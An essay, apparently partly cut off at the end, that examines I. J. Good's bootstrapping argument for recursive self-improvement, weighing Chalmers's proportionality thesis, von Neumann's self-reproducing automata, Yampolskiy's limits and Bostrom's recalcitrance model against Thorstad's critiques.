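# Could a superintelligence build further superintelligences? The bootstrapping argument for recursive self-improvement

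## What is a superintelligence, and why might one build another?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans in almost all intellectual work. Building such a system is itself intellectual work, so if humans can one day do it, a superintelligence should be able to do it better. It should therefore be able to build another superintelligence, which could build a more capable one in turn, and so on.

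The bootstrapping argument concerns what would follow if people built a superintelligence, which no one has yet done. It goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that humanity would never need to invent anything again.

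The argument depends mostly on Good's definition of ultraintelligence, which covers every intellectual activity, including machine design. Anyone who grants that a machine is ultraintelligent has therefore already granted that it designs machines better than people do. This breadth also makes the definition harder to meet. A machine that outclassed everybody at mathematics, law and medicine, but designed computers no better than a competent engineer, would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

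Good does not say what the new machines would be better than. His definition directly supports the claim that they would be better than the machines people design. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills the gap by noting that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine better than any that people can design is also better than that first one.

Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and according to Chalmers he expected one by 2000. He guessed that the first would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", modeled on the brain. He declined to guess what later ones would be like, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

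### Better than whom, and at what?

The word "superintelligence" owes much of its present meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, applied it to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. His later and better-known definition is an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". He leaves open what form a superintelligence takes (such as a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious.

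Good and Bostrom sound alike, and for many purposes the difference between them is small. For the bootstrapping argument it matters in two places.

Definitions of superintelligence do not always make clear whether the comparison is with a single person or with many people together. Good compares his machine with any one man. Bostrom's 1998 wording also suggests a comparison with individual brains, and he says that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They manage tasks that no individual could, but he says they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. His later wording has only "humans", which is ambiguous. In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky requires performance "better than all humans by a significant margin" in every cognitive domain, except where perfect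 play leaves no room to do better, as in tic-tac-toe. His "all humans" could also mean either each human separately or all of them working together.

The ambiguity matters because groups, rather than individuals, build advanced machines. Bostrom noted in the late 1990s that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers, and that a modern factory to make it could cost over $2 billion. A system could be better than each of those engineers at the engineer's own job and still accomplish less than the 400 do together.

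The other difference is whether a superintelligence must outperform humans in all domains or nearly all. From Good's "all", it follows logically that a superintelligence would be better than humans at designing machines. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, and AI research might be one of them. That would be odd, given how much AI research overlaps with programming, mathematics and experimental science, but the definition does not rule it out. Anyone who uses Bostrom's wording, as most people now do, therefore needs a further reason to think a superintelligence would be good at making AI.

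Neither man quantifies "far" or "greatly". Chalmers roughly describes a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

### What building an AI takes

Good wrote about designing machines, and in 1965 one could imagine that design was most of the work of building them. Developers make AI differently today, and the difference affects the argument.

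A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. A training program, rather than a person, sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly so that the model's output comes closer to what its developers want. Researchers design the network's structure, the rule for adjusting the parameters, the material the model learns from, and the way its answers are scored.

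The work runs in a cycle. A researcher proposes a change, such as a cheaper way for the network to handle long documents or new mathematics problems for it to practise on. Reasoning alone seldom settles whether the change will help, so the researcher trains two small models, one with it and one without, and compares them. Some gains vanish as models get bigger, so a promising change has to pass the same test at larger sizes. Changes that still help go into a full training run, which may use thousands of chips for weeks or months. A language model typically first trains to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, then practises tasks that people or programs can grade. Engineers then test the finished model and run it, usually as many copies at once, for customers and the developer's own staff. What they learn from it informs the next proposals.

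This cycle takes three inputs: labour, compute and data. People supply most of the labour, though AI systems contribute a growing share. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists some examples. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks. In 2022 others used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up much of a model's computing time. AI systems now help to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

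Compute means computing hardware in use. Developers use experimental compute to test ideas before training, training compute to make the model, and inference compute to run it. Data covers the text, code and images that a model learns from, human judgements of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Models now generate some of this data.

AI labour and compute overlap because AI researchers run on chips. Ord measures the quantity of AI labour as the compute allocated to it times the efficiency with which the AI uses that compute. Doubling the efficiency therefore doubles the workforce the same chips can run. But a chip running an AI researcher cannot run that researcher's experiments at the same time.

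When somebody says that humans can build a superintelligence, "humans" includes large organisations, their hardware, and writing accumulated over centuries. Intelligence can replace the labour directly, but it can produce only some of the data, and intelligence alone cannot produce chips. To make the bootstrapping argument fairly, we have to assume that the superintelligence can use the same hardware and record of human knowledge that its makers had, and then compare what each can do with them.

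### Four claims in one sentence

Good argues from better machines to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. His argument involves at least four separate claims, which people often conflate. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

The most modest claim is that a superintelligence can build another superintelligence. Copying its own parameters onto new chips would not count, since any computer can copy a file. The system would have to produce an equally capable system through the cycle of proposals, experiments and training. If this claim were true and the others false, each new system would only match the one before it. A superintelligence with the skill to build another might still lack the chips, the permission or the inclination to do it.

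The claim that a superintelligence can build a *better* one is stronger than the claim that it can build an equal. It might need only the methods that produced it to build an equal, but a better one would require methods or resources that its makers did not use. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) calls it the fundamental open problem of the field whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one. The bootstrapping argument assumes that humans can build a superintelligence, which would settle the problem for one case, but their success would not establish that every more capable builder can also surpass itself.

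The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suspected that automata below some critical size could build only less complex automata, while those above it could build automata more complex and of higher potential than themselves. Good's argument instead relies on a comparison between machines and people. For von Neumann, what matters is where a machine stands relative to the threshold, so outperforming people would be informative only if the threshold happened to lie near the human level.

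The next claim is that the series continues. Ord observes that repetition is only implicit in Good's famous passage, although Good says elsewhere in the paper that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. For the series to continue, each new system has to improve on itself in turn, and a good first step does not guarantee a second. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

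Even an endless series of improvements can add up to a limited gain. Suppose each system builds a better one, but the gain halves each time, from 10 points on some scale of ability to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total gain will never reach 20 points, however many systems are built. The bootstrapping argument therefore depends on the size of the improvements as well as their number.

The last claim is that the series speeds up. If each system is 10 per cent more capable than its maker and takes a year to build, capability doubles every seven years or so for as long as the series lasts. This growth is exponential, but its doubling time stays constant. The doubling time would shorten only if the percentage gains grew or the successors arrived sooner. Chalmers therefore treats an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed as logically independent, and economists' growth models give exact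 conditions for acceleration.

Good gave no timescale for his "intelligence explosion", but in current debates the phrase usually means AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. A short run of large, quick steps would be enough for this, even if it hit a ceiling soon afterwards. Showing that the series must end therefore does not rule out an explosion.

The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that Ord credits to Yudkowsky's 2001 work. Yudkowsky had already described a "seed AI" in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). It would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself, and then use the added intelligence to do so again. Authors disagree about how broadly to define the term. Yampolskiy reserves it for a system that gets better at improving itself, with gains that grow over time, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.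 Ord also counts cases where humans still do almost all of the work, where the AI builds a separate successor instead of altering its own files, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

Ord's broad usage is useful because it lets us call something recursive self-improvement without assuming anything about its pace. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening on a small scale since at least 2016, when researchers used AI to find better training procedures.

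## Does outdoing humans imply being able to build a superintelligence?

Of the claims packed into Good's sentence, the most modest is that a superintelligence can build another superintelligence. It seems to follow from the meanings of the words, without any evidence about AI:

1. A superintelligence exceeds humans in every intellectual activity.
2. Humans can build a superintelligence.
3. Building a superintelligence is an intellectual activity.
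4. So a superintelligence can build a superintelligence.

The argument is valid if each of its terms keeps the same meaning throughout, because a system that exceeds humans in some activity can achieve whatever humans can achieve in it. But "humans", "can" and "intelligence" each have more than one meaning, and readers can easily accept each premise in the sense that makes it true without noticing that the senses differ.

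The third premise first needs a narrower definition of "building". In the ordinary sense, building an AI includes pouring the concrete for a data centre, which is not an intellectual activity. "Building" must therefore mean the intellectual work of designing the system, running the experiments, training it and testing the result. The concrete and the chips then count as resources the builder needs.

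### One person or an industry

Good compares his machine with one man at a time, but the humans who might build a superintelligence are thousands of specialists supported by a chip industry. Some newer definitions make a similar comparison. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, describes "artificial general intelligence" as a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as any human, and reports that many people expect such machines to take over the design of smarter ones.

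Outdoing each member of a group, such as the 400 engineers behind a computer chip, does not mean matching the whole group. The AI researcher François Chollet stressed this difference. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he argues that one human in one lifetime cannot design intelligence, since billions have lived and none has done it. That no one has done it is weak evidence that no one can, because the same reasoning would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1900. He is more convincing on the wider point that most of what a clever person achieves depends on tools and knowledge that a civilisation provides. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar line between "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of aids such as technological artifacts. A superintelligence without tools could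 have far more intelligence than any engineer but much less techne than a chip company.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see what the word "individual" added to Chollet's account. But the distinction between individuals and groups matters in the numbered argument. If "humans" means one person throughout, the argument is valid, but its second premise is probably false. If it means organised groups throughout, the argument is also valid, but a superintelligence then has to outdo an industry, which is a much higher bar than Good set. The argument is invalid if superintelligence is defined by comparison with individuals and then assumed to be capable of whatever industries can do.

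However, the gap between individual and group is easier to close for software than for people. Yampolskiy lists several advantages an AI would have over human programmers, including working without breaks, being in many places at once through copying, and having copies that could pursue a common goal with little overhead. Suppose a project employs 3,000 specialists, and a system is better than each of them at that person's job. Then 3,000 copies, one in each job, could supply all the labour. If each copy needs eight chips to work at human pace, the copies need 24,000 chips in total. A single copy running much faster could also do many of the jobs in turn.

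This answer assumes that the copies can organise themselves. Managing a large project is an intellectual activity, so a system that beats humans at all such activities should manage well. Identical copies might still share a blind spot that a mixed team of people would catch. The answer also assumes that somebody provides enough chips to run both the copies and their experiments. With enough hardware, copying can close much of the gap between one mind and an organisation, but factories still have to make that hardware.

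### What "can" takes for granted

A bridge engineer stranded on an island without steel can build a bridge only in the sense that she has the skill. Chalmers separates a capacity from its "defeaters", which keep a system from using it. A defeater may be a lack of motivation or an unfavourable situation, such as a disaster. He admits that the distinction is blurry, since a shortage of resources might either block a capacity or mean that the system never had it.

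For the bootstrapping argument, the fair comparison gives a superintelligence the same resources as its makers. A superintelligence "can" build another if it would succeed when it tried, given the hardware, data, time and permission its makers had. A system that its owner restricts to answering questions about tax law might well have this ability and never get to use it. On this reading the argument is valid, but its conclusion is conditional on the superintelligence having those resources and trying.

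### Broad skill and a single quantity

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that he shifts between different meanings of "intelligence". Sometimes he means the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks. At other times he means a single measure of a mind's general effectiveness, something like an IQ score. The essay also finds a narrower meaning, skill at prediction and planning, which matters more to Bostrom's claims about an AI's goals.

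According to the essay, Bostrom treats intelligence as a broad set of skills when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than humans at improving AI, because improving AI is one of the things humans do. He then treats intelligence as a single quantity when he argues that it would grow exponentially. An equation in which growth is proportional to the present level needs one variable for that level, and a list of separate skills does not provide one.

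Both meanings of intelligence cause a difficulty. If intelligence is a bundle of skills, there may be no general way to raise it, since each skill might need its own improvements and the skills might have to stay in balance. If it is a single quantity, it makes sense to say it grows, but a high score does not guarantee skill at designing AI. The essay points out that we can easily imagine a machine that passes IQ tests and is useless at building better AIs.

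A reply in the comments calls the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could make progress on several abilities at once. The commenter adds that a few features of the human mind may account for nearly all our reasoning. As evidence, he cites an author who credits a handful of learning techniques for his success in languages, investing and writing. Another commenter answers that such stories may owe more to survivorship bias than to the techniques. The suggestion about a few underlying features remains open, but has little support.

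A more general answer needs no such features. A system that beats humans at every cognitive task also beats them at improving translation programs, chess programs, and programs that design AI. This is enough for the numbered argument, which relies only on the breadth of the system's abilities. The essay's objection is stronger against the idea of exponential growth. Skill at playing chess may have little to do with skill at designing chess programs, so a system that improves many of its abilities does not necessarily get better at improving them.

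Chalmers tries to do without a measure of intelligence. He asks for a capacity, such as programming ability, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. If humans can create systems with more of this capacity than they have themselves, it should take off unless something prevents it. Any other capacity that rises with it, such as a kind of reasoning, would take off too. He finds such a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. His version removes the ambiguity, but someone still has to show that a real capacity behaves this way.

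Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows exceptions, so on his definition the numbered argument needs a further premise, that AI design is not one of them. The exception could be quite small. A system might be brilliant at writing code and proving theorems but poor at judging which of a hundred ideas deserves an expensive test.

### What one success would prove

After quoting Chollet, Mind Matters asks why we think we can design a machine that can design an intelligence if we cannot design one ourselves. This challenges the premise that humans can build a superintelligence, which nobody can show at present. But if humans do build one, the premise is true, because they must have been able to do what they did. If they never build one, the argument has no actual machine to apply to.

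That leaves the case where a superintelligence exists but earlier AI systems did an essential part of the work. Humans alone might then have been unable to build it, so outdoing humans would be little evidence that a system could build another. Chalmers's version avoids this problem by comparing each system with its creator, human or artificial. A superintelligence could also make up the difference by using the earlier systems as tools, if they had been preserved. In this case AI systems would have helped to build a superintelligence before any existed, which if anything makes it easier to believe that a superintelligence could build another.

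A harder problem is that doing something once does not establish an ability to do it again. A poor archer sometimes hits a target that a better one misses. Suppose a training method produces a superintelligence in one run out of fifty, and its makers succeed on the first attempt. A second run of the same method would very probably fail, and putting the superintelligence in charge would not change the odds. However, the superintelligence could study a successful run, which its makers had not been able to do, and try to find out why it worked.

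The makers might also have succeeded through scale, training a larger network on more data than anyone before them while understanding little. Their ability would then come largely from having the chips and the data. A superintelligence with the same resources could use the same method, but it might not be able to improve on it.

Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent people. Improving brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, also stops increasing intelligence once the simulation is accurate enough. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. If he is wrong about the method that produces the first superintelligence,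 that system might be able to build others as intelligent as itself but have no obvious way to build more intelligent ones.

### Copies, reruns and new designs

If copying files counted as building, the conclusion would be trivially true without any of the three premises. Von Neumann ran into the same problem when he tried to define self-reproduction for machines. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he noted that a growing crystal reproduces itself by any naive definition, but nobody wants to count it. He suggested a stricter requirement, that a self-reproducing thing must also be able to undergo changes that its offspring inherit. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he wanted to know what it takes for machines to evolve, not merely to replicate.

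A system could take its makers' code, data and settings and repeat a superintelligence's training from the beginning, which falls between copying a superintelligence and inventing one. This would produce a new set of parameters and require real engineering skill and a great deal of compute, but no new ideas. Whether it counts as building a superintelligence is partly a matter of taste.

A more demanding test would give the superintelligence only the knowledge and hardware that its makers started with, without the method they used to build it, and see whether it arrives at an equally capable system. If we define a superintelligence as a system that outdoes whole organisations at every intellectual activity, it passes by definition. If it only has to outdo individuals, the outcome depends on how many copies of it can run, how well they coordinate and how much compute they have.

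### Can anything make something more capable than itself?

It seems possible for an intelligent system to build its equal, but building its superior sounds contradictory to some people, as if the system would have to give its creation more intelligence than it has.

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann observed that two opposite answers to this question both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine needs a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it, so each generation ought to be simpler than its parent. But today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones, which suggests the reverse. By "complication" he meant how involved an object's purposive operations are, rather than how involved the object itself is.

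He then described a machine that breaks the apparent rule. It floats in a container with an unlimited supply of spare parts and has three components. Component A reads a description from a tape and builds whatever the tape describes. Component B copies tapes. Component C runs the other two in order: it has B copy the tape, has A build the new machine, attaches the spare tape to it and sets it loose. With a tape describing A + B + C, the machine makes another machine like itself. Now replace the tape with one that describes A + B + C + D, where D is any further device. If φ(X) stands for the tape describing X, the result is:

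(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

A machine without D has built a machine with D, and the new machine has a tape and can do the same again.

The obvious objection is that the tape already contained a description of D. Von Neumann accepted that, on any reasonable view, a description is as complex as the thing it describes, so whoever wrote the tape supplied the extra complexity. In his scheme, new things come from random changes to the tape. A change to the description of D produces a machine with an altered D, which it passes on to its offspring, while a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile.

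This reasoning led von Neumann to think that a machine must reach a critical size before it can build its equals or betters. He guessed that this size was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate, and he warned that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complication properly. In a later manuscript, he promised positive answers on whether machines could construct and reproduce machines, but he said that the question of whether they could progress from less to more efficient types first needed a clearer formulation. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* has since proved that reproduction usually lowers an entity's "generation rank" from parent to offspring and that a threshold exists. That result concerns the ability to have equally fertile offspring, not intelligence.

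Evolution shows that a process without any intelligence can produce intelligent beings, but it did so by trying enormous numbers of variants over billions of years, which is different from one mind deliberately designing a better one. Chess programs are a closer comparison, because people wrote them and are easily beaten by them. Generating legal moves is simple, but choosing among them is hard. The programmer supplies a method for choosing, and the machine applies it to far more positions than a person could examine. The programmer can therefore give the machine a way to find good moves without knowing those moves. Although such a program plays chess better than its programmer, it is not better at writing chess programs.

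Yampolskiy lists many limits that might constrain a self-improving system. Physics restricts how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can do. In a solved game such as checkers, no further improvement in play is possible. Other problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence. These limits apply to both people and machines, and they would stop a superintelligence from building a better one only if it were already close to them.

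Some of the other limits concern checking. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can test, for every possible program, whether it has a property such as being very intelligent. Löb's theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system from proving its own soundness, which is a problem for an AI that requires proof that its rewritten self will reason correctly. Both results are obstacles for a builder who demands certainty, but human developers test the particular model they have trained, accept some risk of error, and still make progress. Yampolskiy also lists the more practical worry that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above their own level.

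Mahoney's bound on how much complexity self-improvement can add looks like a more serious objection. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If each program writes the next without outside input, the last one can be reconstructed from the first program and the number of generations, n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits of complexity. Yampolskiy notes that some argue, for the same reason, that a program cannot output anything more algorithmically complex than itself.

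But a program can become much more capable while gaining almost no algorithmic complexity. For example, a short program can become an excellent player of a game by playing against itself for long enough. Its skill comes from a great deal of computation. An AI developer is also not a closed system, since it keeps receiving data and the results of experiments.

Yampolskiy also describes a "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works. This could seriously handicap a mind that tries to edit its own workings. It is less of a problem for a mind that trains a successor, because it can train a network without fully understanding the result, as human developers do today.

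The most ambitious item on the list is a supposed proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, which fails because "can" is again ambiguous. The proof assumes a program that cannot solve some problem. If the program rewrites itself and then solves the problem, it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would show that no student ever learns anything. The mistake is to overlook that a program may be unable to solve a problem as it stands but able to make something that solves it.

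Yampolskiy does not think the physical limits settle the matter, because he considers existing systems to be probably very far below them. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies to Toby Walsh's argument that AI may surpass humans without runaway growth. He allows that a singularity may not happen but leans towards thinking it will.

The idea of a superintelligence that builds a superintelligence is coherent, and the argument for it is valid once its terms are fixed. A system that outdoes the organisation that built it at every part of AI development can, with the same resources, do whatever that organisation could do reliably. This conclusion requires a strong definition of superintelligence and concerns only what such a system could do. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Prinz (2013) objects that Chalmers's reasoning, if it were right, would prove by induction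 that the singularity already exists. The objection has little force against a claim about ability, because many things that people could do never happen. The numbered argument would still be sound if each superintelligence could only ever build its equal, at the same cost and in the same time.

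## Would each superintelligence build a better one?

If a superintelligence could only build its equal, Good's intelligence explosion would stop at its first stage. For intelligence to keep rising, each system has to build one better than itself, and by enough that the gains add up to a significant increase. Chalmers gives the most careful argument that this would happen.

### From human level to far beyond it

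Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line of the argument assumes that no defeater, such as a war or a decision to stop, intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not require sudden change. It also assumes that any two systems can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and Chalmers stipulates that running faster does not by itself move a system up that scale.

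Chalmers gives two grounds for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because of a selection effect. Anyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did evolve, however rarely that happens.

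The second premise assumes that the first AI will come from an extendible method, such as machine learning. Human reproduction is not clearly extendible, though Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might make it so. If the first AI came from brain emulation instead, he expects emulated researchers on fast hardware to help find an extendible method. An opponent could resist the premise by claiming one of two strange coincidences: that human intelligence is a local peak with no easy way to improve on it, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level.

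Only the third premise concerns machines that build better machines. AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+ that surpasses its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. Each AIₙ then builds AIₙ₊₁, which exceeds it by at least δ. Chalmers argues that if AIₙ is more intelligent than its own creator by at least δ, it can design something more intelligent than its creator could, again by at least δ. The same reasoning applies to the next system, and enough steps lead to AI++.

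This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also states it for any capacity G, such as programming ability, using ratios instead of differences. Let G(x) be a system's level of the capacity, and G′(x) the highest level it can give to something it creates. Suppose people create a system with δ times their own level, where δ is now a number greater than 1. If G′ rises at least in step with G, then:

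G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) ≥ δ × G(AI₁)

The second inequality holds because AI₀ did create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). AI₁ can therefore create a system with δ times its own level, and after n generations the level is at least δⁿ times the human level. If each generation gains 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to get far beyond the human level. That is a much weaker claim than an unlimited law of growth, but 49 consecutive successes are still a lot to assume.

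### When every step is smaller than the last

Chalmers describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying the gains gives:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

Every system in this endless series is better than its maker, but the total gain is only about 21 per cent, and nearly 20 percentage points of that come in the first four steps. If the first system is slightly cleverer than the cleverest human, all the later ones are still only slightly cleverer. Each superintelligence can therefore build a better one for ever without causing an intelligence explosion.

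Even without a ceiling, intelligence may grow very slowly. Suppose the gains shrink more gradually, from 10 per cent to 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. Intelligence would eventually pass every finite level, but it would take about 620 generations to double and roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ to increase a hundredfold. At one generation per second, the hundredfold increase would take more than a hundred times the present age of the universe.

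The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that the steps might shrink, and Chalmers answered in 2012 that his definitions already require every step to be at least δ. The argument therefore stays valid even if gains shrink, because a system that improves by less than δ doesn't qualify as the next AIₙ₊₁. But the definition can't make real gains stay above δ, so the argument depends entirely on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers largely agrees. He wrote that the success of his arguments might depend mainly on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

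His case for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10 per cent improvement in the relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs worth much more than 10 per cent in the next generation. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person designed nothing important.

David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one example shows at most that the thesis held once. The example also comes from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available and diminishing returns would be hardest to see. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. It is also unclear whether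 Turing's machines could design anything themselves, or whether the gap between him and an average person was small. These criticisms succeed in showing that the Turing comparison gives very little reason to believe the thesis, though they do not show that the thesis is false.

Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument that a teacher offered at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody believes this would happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and their brains limit how much any of them can learn. A defender of Good can reply that an AI designer can increase the learner's capacity as well as improve the lessons. That difference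 is real, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish the conclusion.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to prevent an explosion. If returns do diminish, he has two replies. The first is that a designer isn't limited to small adjustments and can sometimes "leap" to a quite different design, which makes dead ends easier to escape. The second is that speed can partly replace intelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, achieved in years. Such a being would far outclass us even if none of its individual thoughts were beyond us. Relying on speed preserves much of what people mean by superintelligence, but it means dropping the claim that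 each generation must be more intelligent in Chalmers's sense.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Chalmers's argument proceeds generation by generation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats improvement as continuous and separates the effort that goes into it from the difficulty that effort meets. Thorstad sets out Bostrom's formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

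Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. Suppose the AI does all the design work, and a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the optimisation power. If I stands for intelligence, c for a constant and R for recalcitrance, then:

dI/dt = cI / R

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its current level. Growth is then exponential, I(t) = I₀eᵏᵗ with k = c/R, and the doubling time is fixed.

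If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = R₀I, the two factors of I cancel, leaving dI/dt = c/R₀. Intelligence then grows by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. More generally, if recalcitrance rises in proportion to Iᵃ and intelligence starts at 1, then I(t) = (1 + akt)^(1/a), where k = c/R₀. For any positive a, growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling.

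The table shows how long each successive doubling takes if every case starts at the same rate, which would double intelligence in two years if recalcitrance stayed constant.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = kI² | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = kI | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
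| Rises in proportion to √I | dI/dt = k√I | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = k | 2.9 years | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |

A thousandfold increase in intelligence takes about 20 years if recalcitrance is constant, 177 years if it rises with the square root of intelligence, and nearly 2,900 years if it rises in proportion to intelligence. Progress looks much the same at first in all three cases, so an observer could not tell which one applied from a few years of fast progress.

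Bostrom's most dramatic scenario requires recalcitrance to fall. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom supports the scenario with Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip roughly every two years. He supposes that AI capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant human effort. That effort would then have produced larger and larger absolute gains, which means recalcitrance was falling as 1/I. Once the AI's own effort also grows with I, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI².

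Thorstad disputes both suppositions. The research productivity behind Moore's law fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to increase its effort, using vastly more labour and capital to keep up the pace. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip also does not make an AI twice as intelligent.

The correction for effort matters less than it seems, because the eighteenfold rise was in research effort per *doubling*, while recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is effort per *unit*. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three million-fold over those 43 years, so a late doubling added about three million times as many transistors as an early one. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If transistor counts measured intelligence, Bostrom's conclusion would need only a modest adjustment.

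Thorstad's strongest objection concerns intelligence. If ability rose by roughly equal steps each time transistor counts doubled, then each step required eighteen times as much effort by the end as at the start, so recalcitrance rose. But the history of chips doesn't show how much intelligence a doubling adds.

Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The makers of a first brain emulation could soon simplify it and make it run faster. A system could absorb the whole Library of Congress or move to better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Developers already train models on enormous bodies of text, which means much of the gain from reading would come before a superintelligence existed. Bostrom also suggests that only one clever software insight might be missing,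 or that general reasoning ability might cross a threshold and then improve itself quickly. Thorstad says that raising these possibilities restates the hope for an explosion without adding evidence for it, which seems fair.

The top half of Bostrom's formula is also open to question, because twice the AI may not supply twice the design effort. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author defend something close to proportionality in *rebooting the singularity* (2025), whose growth model assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that copies share blind spots and that five runs of a chatbot do not produce ideas five times as good. The co-author replied that copies of an imagined talented researcher, Ava, could retrain and pursue different projects, while a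 company that hires ever more people has to accept weaker candidates. The critic granted that a few Avas would add roughly proportionate output but expected a company made up only of Avas to become a "groupthink factory", though neither side had data on such a company.

### Thorstad's reasons to expect gains to shrink

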